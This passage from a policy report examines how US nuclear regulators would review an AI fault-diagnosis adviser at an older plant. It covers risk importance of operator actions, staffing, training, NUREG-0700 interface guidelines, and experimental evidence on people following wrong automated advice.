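Since this is a modification, the analysis should also cover what the old panels do well. Experienced operators may rely on where a meter is, or on notes they have stuck beside it. A new screen that draws their eyes away from the panels could make them miss some of these cues, even if all its advice is right.

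### Actions that matter most

The owner identifies important human actions by two methods, and an action counts as important if either method identifies it. The first uses the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how combinations of failures could lead to core damage. The assessment includes a human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to fail at each action. Analysts rank the actions with importance measures. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which total risk would rise if the crew always failed at the action. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of total risk that comes from accident sequences in which the crew fails at the action. Common cut-offs are a factor of two for risk achievement worth and half a per cent for Fussell-Vesely importance.

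Isolating a ruptured steam generator shows how this works. Keep the earlier invented figures of four ruptures in 1,000 reactor-years and core damage in one of every 100 failures to isolate. Suppose also that crews fail one time in 100, and that the plant's total core damage frequency is 2 in 100,000 reactor-years. Failed isolation then contributes

0.004 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 4 in 10 million per reactor-year,

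which is 2 per cent of the total. If crews always failed, the contribution would be 100 times larger, and total risk would be about three times its present value. The action passes both cut-offs.

Fussell-Vesely importance depends on the assumed failure rate of one in 100, which the adviser might change, while risk achievement worth hardly depends on it. Risk achievement worth gives an idea of how high the risk could get if the software regularly misled crews, so it is the better guide to how much scrutiny the adviser deserves.

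The second way is through the plant's licensing analyses. Any operator action the accident analysis relies on counts as important, regardless of the risk model's results. So does any action the owner needs as a backup in case a shared fault disables the digital safety systems. In the example, the accident analysis already relies on the crew to isolate the generator within 30 minutes, so the action would be on the list even if its risk were tiny.

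Once an action is on the list, the owner has to explain how function allocation, task analysis, interface design, procedures and training each make errors less likely and easier to catch. For a modification, the owner also asks whether the change alters an important action or creates a new one. The adviser arguably creates one, because crews would have to recognise and reject a wrong suggestion about which generator has ruptured. An owner might leave this action out because it is part of the isolation task, but a reviewer should want it listed separately, since otherwise nobody has to estimate how often crews would fail at it.

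### Crew, procedures and training

For staffing, the owner uses the task analysis to decide how many people the work needs and what they must know. The NRC wants the owner to consider whether each person can maintain situation awareness in their own area, whether the crew can still carry out tasks such as peer checking, and the demands of using several procedures at once. With the adviser, the crew could easily have E-0 open while the screen shows a step from the tube rupture procedure.

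The crew counts on the shift technical advisor for an independent view of the plant. This person seems a natural choice to watch the screen, since the job is already to analyse the plant without working the controls, but the crew loses that independent check if the shift technical advisor forms a view by reading the software's ranking. One alternative is for the shift technical advisor to reach a diagnosis before looking at the screen, although that takes up some of the time the software is meant to save.

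The owner could not use the adviser to run a crew smaller than the federal minimum without an exemption. NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of staff slides, lists alternatives to that minimum among the issues the staff expect for advanced reactors. At an existing plant, the minimum crew has to be able to check the AI's advice.

Under the NRC's criteria, emergency operating procedures should be based on symptoms and have clearly specified entry conditions. A 70 per cent probability of a ruptured tube is a conclusion about a cause, so a procedure that used it as an entry condition would no longer be based on symptoms. It would be safer for the owner to leave the entry conditions alone and add a short instruction telling the crew when to look at the adviser and which readings must agree before anyone acts on its advice.

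The owner also has to keep procedures consistent with each other as they change, and that duty would have to extend to the software. If the plant moves a step in the tube rupture procedure without updating the adviser, the adviser will direct operators to the wrong place. If the adviser substantially changes tasks that matter to safety, the owner should validate the affected procedures again.

The training criteria address failure most directly. Operators should learn how and why instrument and control systems degrade, how that affects their work, how to notice it, how to compensate, and how to switch smoothly to a backup. They should also learn new decision rules and unlearn old ones that no longer fit.

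For an AI adviser, this means teaching operators the particular ways it can be wrong. A stuck sensor can mislead it, as the valve light misled the crew at Three Mile Island. Two simultaneous faults may look like a third. Unless its designers gave it a way to report that nothing fits, the model has to divide its probabilities among the faults it knows, even when the actual fault was not in its training data. Xiao and colleagues' diagnosis model had learned seven scenarios, and an operator using a similar model would need to know which seven. A retrained version might fail differently, so crews may need new training each time.

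Instructors also have to decide how often the adviser should be wrong in the simulator. Crews learn to trust an adviser that is nearly always right there and to ignore one that is wrong half the time. One partial answer comes from airport security, which mixes training trials into baggage screeners' real work so that they stay able to spot very rare targets. Nobody would want fake advice in a working control room during an accident, but instructors could include wrong suggestions in ordinary simulator sessions without warning.

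### The argument over dividing the work

The main technical basis for the NRC's function allocation criteria dates from the early 1980s, and much of it goes back to the psychologist Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what people and machines each do better. NRC staff have been studying whether newer work gives them reason to update that technical basis. They screened 8,729 sources, kept 123, and published their findings in the journal *Energies* as *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role of Automation* (2025).

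Of those papers, 111 discussed how to keep people "in the loop", meaning aware of what is going on and able to step in. Nearly all recommended leaving decisions to people, especially where the risk is high. Most favored moderate automation, in which a machine acts after a person approves, or acts and leaves time for a person to intervene. They also favored adjusting the division of work between person and machine as conditions change, over keeping it fixed, and most recommended that the person control the adjustments.

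The staff's own example is a steam generator tube rupture, where they suggest that automation could carry out the steps that isolate the generator while the operator concentrates on decisions that need more thought. The adviser does almost the opposite, leaving the crew all the valve work and taking on part of the thinking. An owner has an understandable reason for this, since software that moves valves would face a much harder licensing case. But the division of labour is then based on what is easy to approve, and the literature offers little support for it as a way to keep operators alert.

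The review's consensus shows what researchers recommend, but a count of papers gives little indication of how large the effects are. To keep the work manageable, the staff dropped any search term that returned more than 1,000 results and compensated by checking reference lists, which supplied 44 of the papers. They also excluded papers mainly about trust, according to Dickerson's slides, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms of Autonomy*. That limit is sensible for a review of allocation methods, but misplaced trust is much of the problem with an AI adviser.

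Kelly Dickerson, who works in the NRC's research office, answers "Not necessarily" in her slides to the question of whether the methods need to change. She thinks the existing frameworks can accommodate AI fairly easily, because it only adds to the list of things a machine can do. But she warns that giving the machine more to do can make the whole system perform worse. People may disengage, spend effort on monitoring the machine, or distrust it and take over at a bad moment. Of the tasks the adviser would do, she puts fault detection among the stable tasks that need little diagnosis, and fault diagnosis and procedure selection among those that call for diagnosis and strategy.

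Dickerson is less sure that the old methods can handle passive safety features, such as cooling by natural circulation. The *Energies* review goes further and says traditional methods have a fundamental gap because they treat people, software and safety features separately. This matters a lot for new reactors but much less for a 1970s plant with an extra screen. If the NRC updates its guidance, little of it may apply to AI advisers at older plants.

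An exception would be an adviser that changes its own behaviour, such as by hiding its ranking when confidence is low or the crew seems overloaded. The review cites earlier NRC research that found existing guidance covers monitoring and failure detection for such adaptive systems, but not what triggers a change or how operators' roles shift when it happens. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has already revised its equivalent guide, *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023), which now has longer principles on automation and a new structure that follows an international standard.

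Andreas Bye, chief scientist at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, spoke at a March 2026 NRC conference session, *Me, Myself, and AI*, whose blurb described AI as redefining "operational boundaries". Bye then argued in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) that engineers should first define the boundaries, then set requirements for each area according to its risk, and only then ask whether a given AI can meet them. Bye had also given the abstract to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it to write the paper, but discarded the draft, which concluded that AI does redefine the boundaries.

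Bye cares most about whether a tool is inside the control loop, meaning the functions that directly influence the plant in real time. Operators are part of that loop. A tool that helps engineers search old event reports is outside it, because they have time to think about the results. If the same tool starts advising operators during an event, it is inside, and Bye would treat it like any other advisory system there. An adviser with no direct connection to the controls is still connected to them through the crew, so the lack of a direct connection is a weak argument that it is harmless.

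Bye also separates trustworthiness, which is how good the system's answers are, from trust, which is how the user feels about them. Because an operator can trust a bad system or distrust a good one, an owner who reports only the model's accuracy has addressed trustworthiness but not trust.

Bye notes that AI engineers may be satisfied with 94 per cent correct answers, while nuclear process control works with failure rates nearer one in a million. That comparison is too harsh on an adviser whose advice the crew can check, since no human diagnosis is that reliable either. Elsewhere in the paper, Bye accepts that the safety claim need not depend on the AI if it rests on conventional systems working in parallel. A reference tool could qualify on those terms if the crew's own diagnosis stays independent of it, but the credited adviser could not, because without it the crew misses the 15-minute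 limit.

Bye writes that if people are to oversee AI, designers must build that role in from the start. An older plant cannot do this, because its designers settled the crew's role decades ago. The nearest equivalent is for the owner to write down the crew's new role before choosing the software, and to test that role in a simulator while it is still easy to change.

Bye expects existing methods of human reliability analysis to keep working, because most modern ones start from the person and the task, whatever the technology. That seems right, but an analyst still has to estimate the probability that a crew will follow a wrong suggestion, and the only good source for that estimate is data on people who have been given wrong suggestions.

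## The interface guidelines and what they say about advisory software

A reviewer can find some faults in an AI adviser without testing it on operators, by comparing its screen, or even a drawing of the screen, with the NRC's interface guidelines in NUREG-0700. This check takes little effort and catches a lot of bad design. It is weaker on hazards specific to machine learning, because the guidelines relevant to an adviser come mostly from research on older automation, and some go back to the expert systems of the early 1990s.

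### How a reviewer checks a screen

*Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) has 15 sections. The early sections cover basic elements such as text, menus and switches. Later sections cover whole systems such as alarms and computer-based procedures, followed by workstations and rooms, and finally support such as maintenance. All the guidelines concern the people who use the equipment. Other NRC reviewers judge the instruments and software behind the screen, so a screen could satisfy every guideline while showing a wrong diagnosis.

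Each guideline has a number, a title and a short rule, often with a note giving a reason or example. Under guideline 9.3-6, for example, operators should be able to request the basis for automation's actions and recommendations.

*Advanced Human-System Interface Design Review Guideline* (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, 1994) sets out for the NRC the steps for checking an interface against guidelines. A team collects the design documents and chooses a sample of operator tasks. It describes those tasks and the parts of the interface they use, picks the guidelines that apply, compares the interface with them and interprets the results. Today the owner normally makes this comparison first, and NRC staff review its method and findings.

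For the adviser, the sample would surely include a ruptured steam generator tube. If the screen named the damaged generator "SG-B" while the panel labels read "SG 2", the owner would record the mismatch as a human engineering discrepancy, assess its importance, and either fix it or justify leaving it alone. This one would need fixing because a crew that misread the name could isolate the wrong generator. Other mismatches may be harmless. O'Hara and colleagues point out that the guidelines are generic and that a particular design may have a good reason to depart from one.

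The guidelines also list the limits of this kind of review. Passing it is necessary but not sufficient to show that a crew can run the plant. The guidelines do not consider how long a task takes, so a review cannot show whether three minutes is enough to check a suggestion. They handle trade-offs between guidelines poorly, and they lag behind new technology because experts must agree on a guideline before it is included. However, a guideline review covers every use of a screen, while simulator tests can sample only a few accidents.

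### What became of the guidelines for decision aids

The first edition of NUREG-0700, from 1981, predates most computer displays in control rooms. For the 1994 update, the NRC's contractors found more than 50 sets of human factors guidelines and gave priority to those that were clearly traceable to research and had outside peer review. The update's "Analysis and Decision Aids" section had 18 guidelines for knowledge-based systems, which were programs that reasoned from a stored set of rules and the closest thing at the time to an AI adviser.

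The 18 guidelines were quite demanding. The program should explain its rules, knowledge and conclusions at any point, in as much detail as the user wanted. It should state how certain it was and why, and warn the user when it could not handle a problem. Operators should not have to cancel other tasks to use it. Afterwards they should be able to call up each rule the program had used and see the conclusion it led to.

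The NRC was already merging this material into Revision 1 of NUREG-0700, published in 1996 as NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guideline* with a separate checklist and review software. That edition evidently kept some guidance on decision aids, because FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of human factors rules from the US aviation regulator, cites it as a source for the rule that users should see clearly how a decision aid relates to their task.

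In 2002, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues) had a section on the "computerized operator support system", one of six systems with their own guidelines. *The Initial Development of a Computerized Operator Support System* describes a prototype for the system that controls the volume and chemistry of the reactor's water. It defines the term as software that gives rapid assessments, computations and recommendations to support operators' judgement in fast-moving events. The hypothetical adviser fits this definition well.

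*Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, Revision 3 (O'Hara and Fleger, 2020), lists "automation system" instead. Operator support systems became subsection 9.7 of the new Section 9. In Revision 4 that subsection is about a page long, while the 18 guidelines of 1994 took up two. Coverage shrank less than this suggests, because several rules in subsection 9.3 closely resemble the old ones. Under subsection 9.3, operators should still be able to question the software and control how much detail it gives, and the software should still ask them for as little information as possible.

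Most of Section 9 comes from a 2010 Brookhaven National Laboratory report, which O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) summarised in a conference paper, *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*. They sorted automation by six features, including its level, the task it supports and its reliability, then reviewed the research on each and wrote guidelines under seven headings. Six of those headings are now subsection titles in Section 9, word for word. The seventh covered tolerating errors and managing failures, and the NRC now keeps its guidance on failures, for all kinds of equipment, in Section 14. None of the seven headings was for operator support systems, so Section 9.7 probably comes from the 2002 section.

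The 2026 abstract lists minor updates to Sections 1, 2, 6, 7 and 10, a new Section 15, and formatting and readability changes throughout. Section 9 is not listed, and its eight subsections have the same titles and order as in 2020. Unless the formatting changes altered its substance, a reviewer who checks a learned model in 2026 will use guidelines based largely on research published by 2010.

O'Hara and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in the research behind the guidelines. Many of the studies used students doing fairly simple tasks at a desktop computer, while the guidelines are for highly trained operators in complex control rooms. There was also less research on interface design than on trust or levels of automation. O'Hara and colleagues found no easy answer to how designers should measure reliability and show it to users, especially for software that assesses a situation or plans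 a response, and an adviser does both.

### The sections that apply

*Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* (Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, 2020) describes how a reviewer combines the parts of NUREG-0700. The reviewer starts with the most specific guidelines for the technology, which for an AI adviser would be those in Section 9.7. The reviewer then adds the general guidelines on automation and uses the other sections for ordinary features such as alarms and displays. Appendix B covers the design process and training, and reviewers apply it case by case.

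Section 8, on computer-based procedures, applies because the adviser proposes a procedure and a step. The section covers how software assesses steps, how it tracks the crew's path through a procedure, and what the crew uses if the software fails. The adviser does well on the last point because E-0 stays on paper. In 2007 the NRC added interim guidance on computer procedures for emergencies, DI&C-ISG-05, which directed reviewers to look at how much such a system automates and how it interacts with the plant's controls. Some functions and human performance issues still lacked up-to-date NRC guidance, according to *Review of the IEEE Standard for Computerized Operating Procedure Systems*, which was written while an engineering association was drafting its own standard.

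Section 14 covers degraded conditions, meaning faults in the interface or in the instruments and controls behind it. Its titles include invalid data, unvalidated data, the source of information, the cause of a failure and the move to a backup. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) explains where these guidelines came from. Researchers reviewed standards, experiments and failures at operating plants, and analyzed how faults in a digital feedwater controller would affect its displays and operators. Outside experts then reviewed the guidance. A draft came out in 2010, the guidelines went into NUREG-0700 in 2020, and the final report followed in December 2025. If a guideline on retraining AI advisers took as long, an owner could retrain an adviser many times before the NRC finished it.

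Section 15, new in 2026, covers how displays and other aids work together. It is organised around what the crew does: monitoring and assessing the plant, planning and carrying out a response, and working as a team. Part of it covers group-view displays, which the whole crew can see, and the individual displays used alongside them.

Section 15 should require the owner to decide who sees the adviser's screen. If only the shift technical advisor has it, the rest of the crew depends on a spoken summary, which might leave out the 20 per cent chance of a leak inside containment. If everyone can see it, the crew may have nobody with an independent view. Either arrangement could be acceptable, but the owner should be able to explain its choice.

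### The adviser's screen against the guidelines

Suppose the screen shows the ranked faults with their percentages, the proposed procedure step and the time, and an "Explain" button brings up a short paragraph, written by a language model, on why the top fault is likely. The two guidelines below whose numbers begin with 5 are from 1994, and the others are from 2020.

| What the reviewer looks for | Guideline | Result |
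|---|---|---|
| Messages do not disrupt other work unnecessarily | 9.3-10 | Met: the ranking changes silently, with no pop-ups |
| Operators can ask for the basis of a recommendation | 9.3-6 | Met on its face: the button brings up reasons |
| The software states its certainty and the reason for that estimate | 5.1-12 | Failed: it gives percentages with no account of where they come from |
| The software warns when a situation is beyond it | 5.1-13 | Failed: the percentages always add up to 100 across the faults it has learned |
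| Operators can tell when data are invalid | 14.3-3 | Failed: a bad sensor reading feeds the ranking without any mark on the screen |
| Operators can tell that a retrained model is running | None clearly applies | Silent |
| The explanation is true | None clearly applies | Silent |

The owner could try to fix the confidence failure by adding a line such as "In simulator tests, faults rated near 70 per cent were present in 68 of 100 cases" (again invented), but a reviewer who only looks at the screen cannot tell whether that figure is right or whether it holds for this kind of accident. The 1994 note suggests a scale from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true), so its aim was to show certainty, and whether the number was accurate was a separate question. Under one of the principles in the 2010 paper, the interface should also help people trust automation to the right degree, for example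 by giving its reliability in different uses. An adviser might be excellent on large tube ruptures and poor on small steam leaks, and a single percentage would not show the difference.

The missing warning is harder to fix. A designer can make a rule-based program display a message when no rule fits. A learned model would need a separate check on whether current plant readings resemble its training data, and the owner would have to show that this check works too. An owner might prefer to record the discrepancy and argue that operator training will deal with it. The reviewer should be reluctant to accept that, because confidently misidentifying an accident does the most harm when the accident is unfamiliar.

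A straightforward remedy for stale or invalid data is to list the readings behind the ranking on the screen, with the time and status of each, and withhold the ranking when an important one is missing. Section 14 covers this well, but it deals with equipment that has degraded or failed. The valve light that misled the crew at Three Mile Island had not failed, so an adviser could mark every failed sensor correctly and still make the same mistake.

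No guideline directly covers retraining the adviser. The nearest are 9.6-3 to 9.6-5, on automation that changes how much it does while the plant is running. Under these, operators should get notice of such a change in time to stop it, learn what triggered it, and see confirmation that it has happened. A reviewer could reasonably apply them to a new model version and ask for a version number on the screen and a briefing for each crew. But the guidelines concern changes in who does what, and a retrained adviser does the same job with different answers. An owner who declined the reviewer's requests could argue that it had not departed from any guideline, so there would be no discrepancy to record.

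The generated text is the most troubling item because the screen fails 9.3-6 without the button that produces it, but appears to comply once the button is added. The operator could get a clear, well-written reason for the advice, such as that radiation in the condenser exhaust has been rising for four minutes, when the reading is actually flat. A strict reviewer could still object, since 9.3-6 is meant partly to help operators verify recommendations. But the reviewer would first have to catch the error, and checking a sample of screens might not reveal it.

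The 1994 guidelines would be stricter about this text. Under 5.1-16, the program should be able to recall each rule it used and connect it to the conclusion, so the explanation had to come from the program's own reasoning. When a language model explains another model's output, the explanation doesn't come from that model's reasoning. Applied literally, the guideline would rule out almost any learned model, since there are no rules to recall. A more workable version would have ordinary software build the explanation from live readings in fixed wording, giving each reading's value and its place on the panel. The explanation would be less fluent, but an operator could check each line against the panel.

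Guideline 9.3-12 could even make matters worse. It calls for automation to monitor what operators do, as far as possible, and alert them to likely errors. If the adviser had named the wrong steam generator, it might warn a crew that was isolating the right one. The guideline works well for software that compares actions with a written procedure, but an owner should be wary of applying it to a diagnosis from a machine-learning model.

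### How the NRC has looked for gaps before

The NRC has already studied whether its guidance covers adaptive automation, a new kind of automation that adjusts in real time how much it does, for example by taking over a task when an operator's workload gets too high. An earlier NRC study had drawn on a review of the research, interviews with experts and a visit to a plant designer that was developing such systems. From that study, Higgins and colleagues took a list of the features that matter to human performance, which were the ways the work can be divided, the triggers that switch between them, and the displays and controls. They then checked NUREG-0711 and NUREG-0700 for each feature and graded the guidance as sufficient, sufficient at a high level but open to improvement, or insufficient.

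The guidance covered the features that adaptive systems share with other automation well, but it was weak on the new ones. Six design questions concerned the divisions of work and the triggers for switching between them. The guidance was insufficient on five and sufficient only at a high level on the sixth. For instance, it did not address how many divisions of work an operator can keep track of. It also did not directly cover the threshold that triggers a switch, although a badly chosen threshold could pass tasks back and forth every few seconds.

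The same method would suit learned advice. The features might be the source of the diagnosis, the meaning of the percentages, the limits of the training data, generated text, and retraining. The grade for guidance on detecting failures would probably change. Higgins and colleagues rated that guidance as sufficient because they had found no kind of failure unique to adaptive systems, but a learned adviser can fail in an unusual way. The model can give a confident wrong answer while every sensor, wire and computer is working, so there is no failed component to report under Section 14.

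Because the method compares documents with a list, it can only find gaps that someone thought to list, and it does not test whether reviewers would catch a bad design. O'Hara co-wrote both the study and the guidelines it examined, so the team knew unusually well what each guideline was for, though an outsider might have graded the guidelines more harshly. The NRC does not appear to have published a similar study of advisory software based on machine learning.

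The closest work is a 2025 review article from Idaho National Laboratory, *Human Factors Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Power Plants*. It covers ways to make AI explainable, ideas about trust, methods for designing human-AI teams, and current industry practice and regulation. It ends with research gaps and recommendations. Its topics could supply much of the list of features, and the adaptive automation study shows how to use such a list to grade each guideline.

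### Whether the existing guidelines are enough

One argument that the existing guidelines are enough is that operators need to know the same things about advice whatever software produced it: where it comes from, how certain it is and whether the data behind it are good. The NRC listed those needs in 1994. The adviser in the example failed three guidelines, and an owner who fixed all three problems would have a much better screen. Reviewers can also use the design process considerations in Appendix B, and the NRC does not treat a guideline check as the whole review. Later simulator tests can show what the check missed. New guidelines could take ten years, judging by the history of Sections 9 and 14.

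The case that the guidelines are not enough rests on the two rows in the table that they do not address, false explanations and unannounced changes in behaviour. Both are among the main hazards of learned software. A reviewer who finds either one can cite only general principles, and another reviewer may let it pass. Guidelines also shape what designers build. If any explanation satisfies 9.3-6, owners will add explanations, and a persuasive one may lead operators to check the advice less. The research behind Section 9 did not settle how to show operators the reliability of software that makes diagnoses, which is the information they would need most when using the adviser.

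The case for new guidelines seems stronger for a credited adviser. The additions could be few: each statement in an explanation should point to a reading that the operator can check, the screen should show the model's version, and the software should be able to report that no known fault fits. Until the NRC adopts such guidelines, a reviewer can raise these points in questions to the owner, and the owner can write them into its own style guide. The NRC also uses NUREG-0700 to review style guides, so reviewers would see the rules before the owner had built anything.

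The owner could also test the open questions during design. Under Section 8 of NUREG-0711, the NRC reviews how an owner develops an interface, including two kinds of test. Trade-off evaluations compare design options on aspects of human performance that matter for the task. In performance-based tests, the owner measures how well people perform using a design. Higgins and colleagues found the criterion for trade-off evaluations insufficient for adaptive systems, because it leaves out how automation can affect operators' awareness and workload, and what happens when the automation fails. An owner could address this by including wrong suggestions in the tests from the start.

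Three versions of the adviser would be worth comparing: one that shows only the ranked list, one that adds the readings behind it, and one that stays blank until the crew enters its own diagnosis. Simulator tests with a few crews could not establish which version is safe, but they would probably show whether anyone looks at the readings or presses the "Explain" button. At that stage, the owner could still change the screen without starting another section 50.59 review.

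## Laboratory experiments on following automated advice

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have deliberately given people wrong automated advice to see how many follow it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes one of the first studies, from 1992, in which an automated checklist told pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did, but so did a quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist, so the software did not cause every error. Estimating the effect of wrong advice in a control room requires the error rates both with wrong advice and with no advice, and some experiments measure only the first.

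### Acting on wrong advice, and missing what the aid left out

Researchers say a person makes a commission error when they act on wrong advice, as the pilots did, and an omission error when they miss something the aid did not report. As an example of an omission error, Jovchevski and colleagues describe a pilot who misses a drift in altitude because the autopilot raised no alert, although the altimeter plainly disagrees with the flight plan.

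A crew would make a commission error if it isolated steam generator B because the AI adviser identified it as ruptured, when the rupture was in A. It would make an omission error if the adviser's ranking left out a small leak inside containment and nobody checked the containment readings. Either error would reflect bias only if available evidence showed that the software was wrong. If every instrument reading were consistent with the wrong diagnosis, the crew would be mistaken but not biased, and better checking would not help.

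Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, tied both errors to attention. They linked automation bias to complacency, an older term for monitoring a machine less carefully than one should. When a machine does a job well, people shift some of their attention elsewhere. This usually does no harm because the machine is right, so the habit can grow unnoticed.

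According to the review, the size of the effect depends on the person, the situation and the system. Bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting analysis, and when it doesn't indicate its confidence in each case. The adviser recommends a step, which may strengthen bias, but its percentages might reduce it if they are accurate.

### Experiments with a simulated life-support system

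Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied attention and checking with a computer task designed to resemble control room work. Participants supervised a space capsule's life-support system, which ran by itself until something broke. When an alarm came on, they had to work out which of nine faults had occurred, order the right repair, and control the system by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. They also had two side jobs, including logging the carbon dioxide level every minute. The screen hid each reading until the participant clicked on it, so the researchers knew which readings each person had checked.

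The first experiment had 56 engineering students, in four groups of 14. One group worked without help. Another had an aid that gave a diagnosis, and a third had an aid that also listed actions to take. The last group's aid did both, then carried out the actions once the student confirmed. The AI adviser is closest to the aid that gave a diagnosis and listed actions. The researchers told the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check it before ordering a repair.

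While the aid was right, students who had it worked faster and diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for those without it. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 working alone got the same fault right. The share who accepted it ranged from 36 to 50 per cent across the three versions of the aid and was lowest for the most automated version. With 14 students per version, those differences could easily be due to chance, so the experiment can't rule out that the degree of automation matters.

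Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so an instructor watching them would have seen them check all the right things. Manzey and colleagues describe this as looking but not seeing. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings disagreed with the aid and spent longer on each one, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

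To find out what such people had taken in, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students, using only the most automated version of the aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had been. They also varied how many correct diagnoses came before the wrong one and whether the student had seen the aid fail once at the start of the session. The table shows how many students followed the wrong diagnosis.

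| Correct diagnoses beforehand | Aid had never failed | Aid had failed once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Across all rows, about 20 per cent of students followed the wrong diagnosis if the aid had never failed before, compared with 4.5 per cent if it had. Students who had seen a failure also opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent for the others. Their trust in the aid rose again as it continued to be right, but they did not check less, so a questionnaire about trust would have been a poor guide to their behaviour.

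A longer run of correct advice did not make students more likely to follow the wrong advice. This counts slightly against the idea that good experience makes people careless, though 20 faults is a short history.

Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped a necessary reading. Four had looked at everything but could not report it correctly. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower. Only one student followed the aid knowing that the evidence was against it.

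Jovchevski and colleagues would call that last case strong automation bias. In their weak form, people never consult the contrary evidence. The four who looked at the evidence without taking it in don't fit either description neatly, and they should worry an interface designer most. Listing the readings next to the adviser's ranking would show operators the evidence but wouldn't ensure that they absorb it. Reading each value aloud, as crews already do with E-0, might help more, but the students worked alone and the experiments did not test it.

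### Cadets and doctors

The newer studies use AI advice, and several use people closer to the job. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a suggestion labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

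On the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include trials where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, so the cadets were still less than half as likely to follow it.

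Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them better at using good advice. But that figure counts people who did not change their answer, and the size of the totals suggests that many of them had already answered correctly.

Kahn and colleagues think military training and teaching about AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools had become far more familiar. The cadets also did much better in practice on the task, getting 77 per cent right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but people who can't tell the aircraft apart have a decent reason to take advice.

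Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it described it as still in testing. In the experiment, the label had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues interpret the difference as good calibration, which it would be in ordinary life. An owner who tells crews that the adviser has passed its validation tests should expect them to follow it more readily, including when it is wrong.

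Doctors did less well in the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3 per cent on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

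Experience seems to give people some protection against wrong automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build confidence in the system. A good AI adviser at a plant would build operators' confidence in much the same way during its first months.

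Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7 per cent of the time. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI. A reactor crew with a 15-minute limit might also rely more on AI advice.

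These percentages can't be compared directly, because some count every trial, some only the trials with wrong advice, and some only the people who were right at first. In all of these studies, training and expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) was more optimistic, based on 13 studies. Those that found clear automation bias mostly used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts on tasks unlike their own. Evidence of bias was weak or absent when experts did work they knew. An owner could cite the survey as a reason to expect licensed operators to do better than students, but the mammogram study is a strong counterexample, so the survey is not a reason to skip the test.

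A reviewer can learn little about omission errors from these experiments. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not measure them. In Manzey's experiments, the alarm came on for every fault, including the one the aid misdiagnosed, so participants never had to notice a problem unprompted.

### Explanations, forced checks and a first judgement

Explaining the advice has had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from the language model GPT-4. Advice with step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with no advice. A ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses, with short justifications, produced no significant gain.

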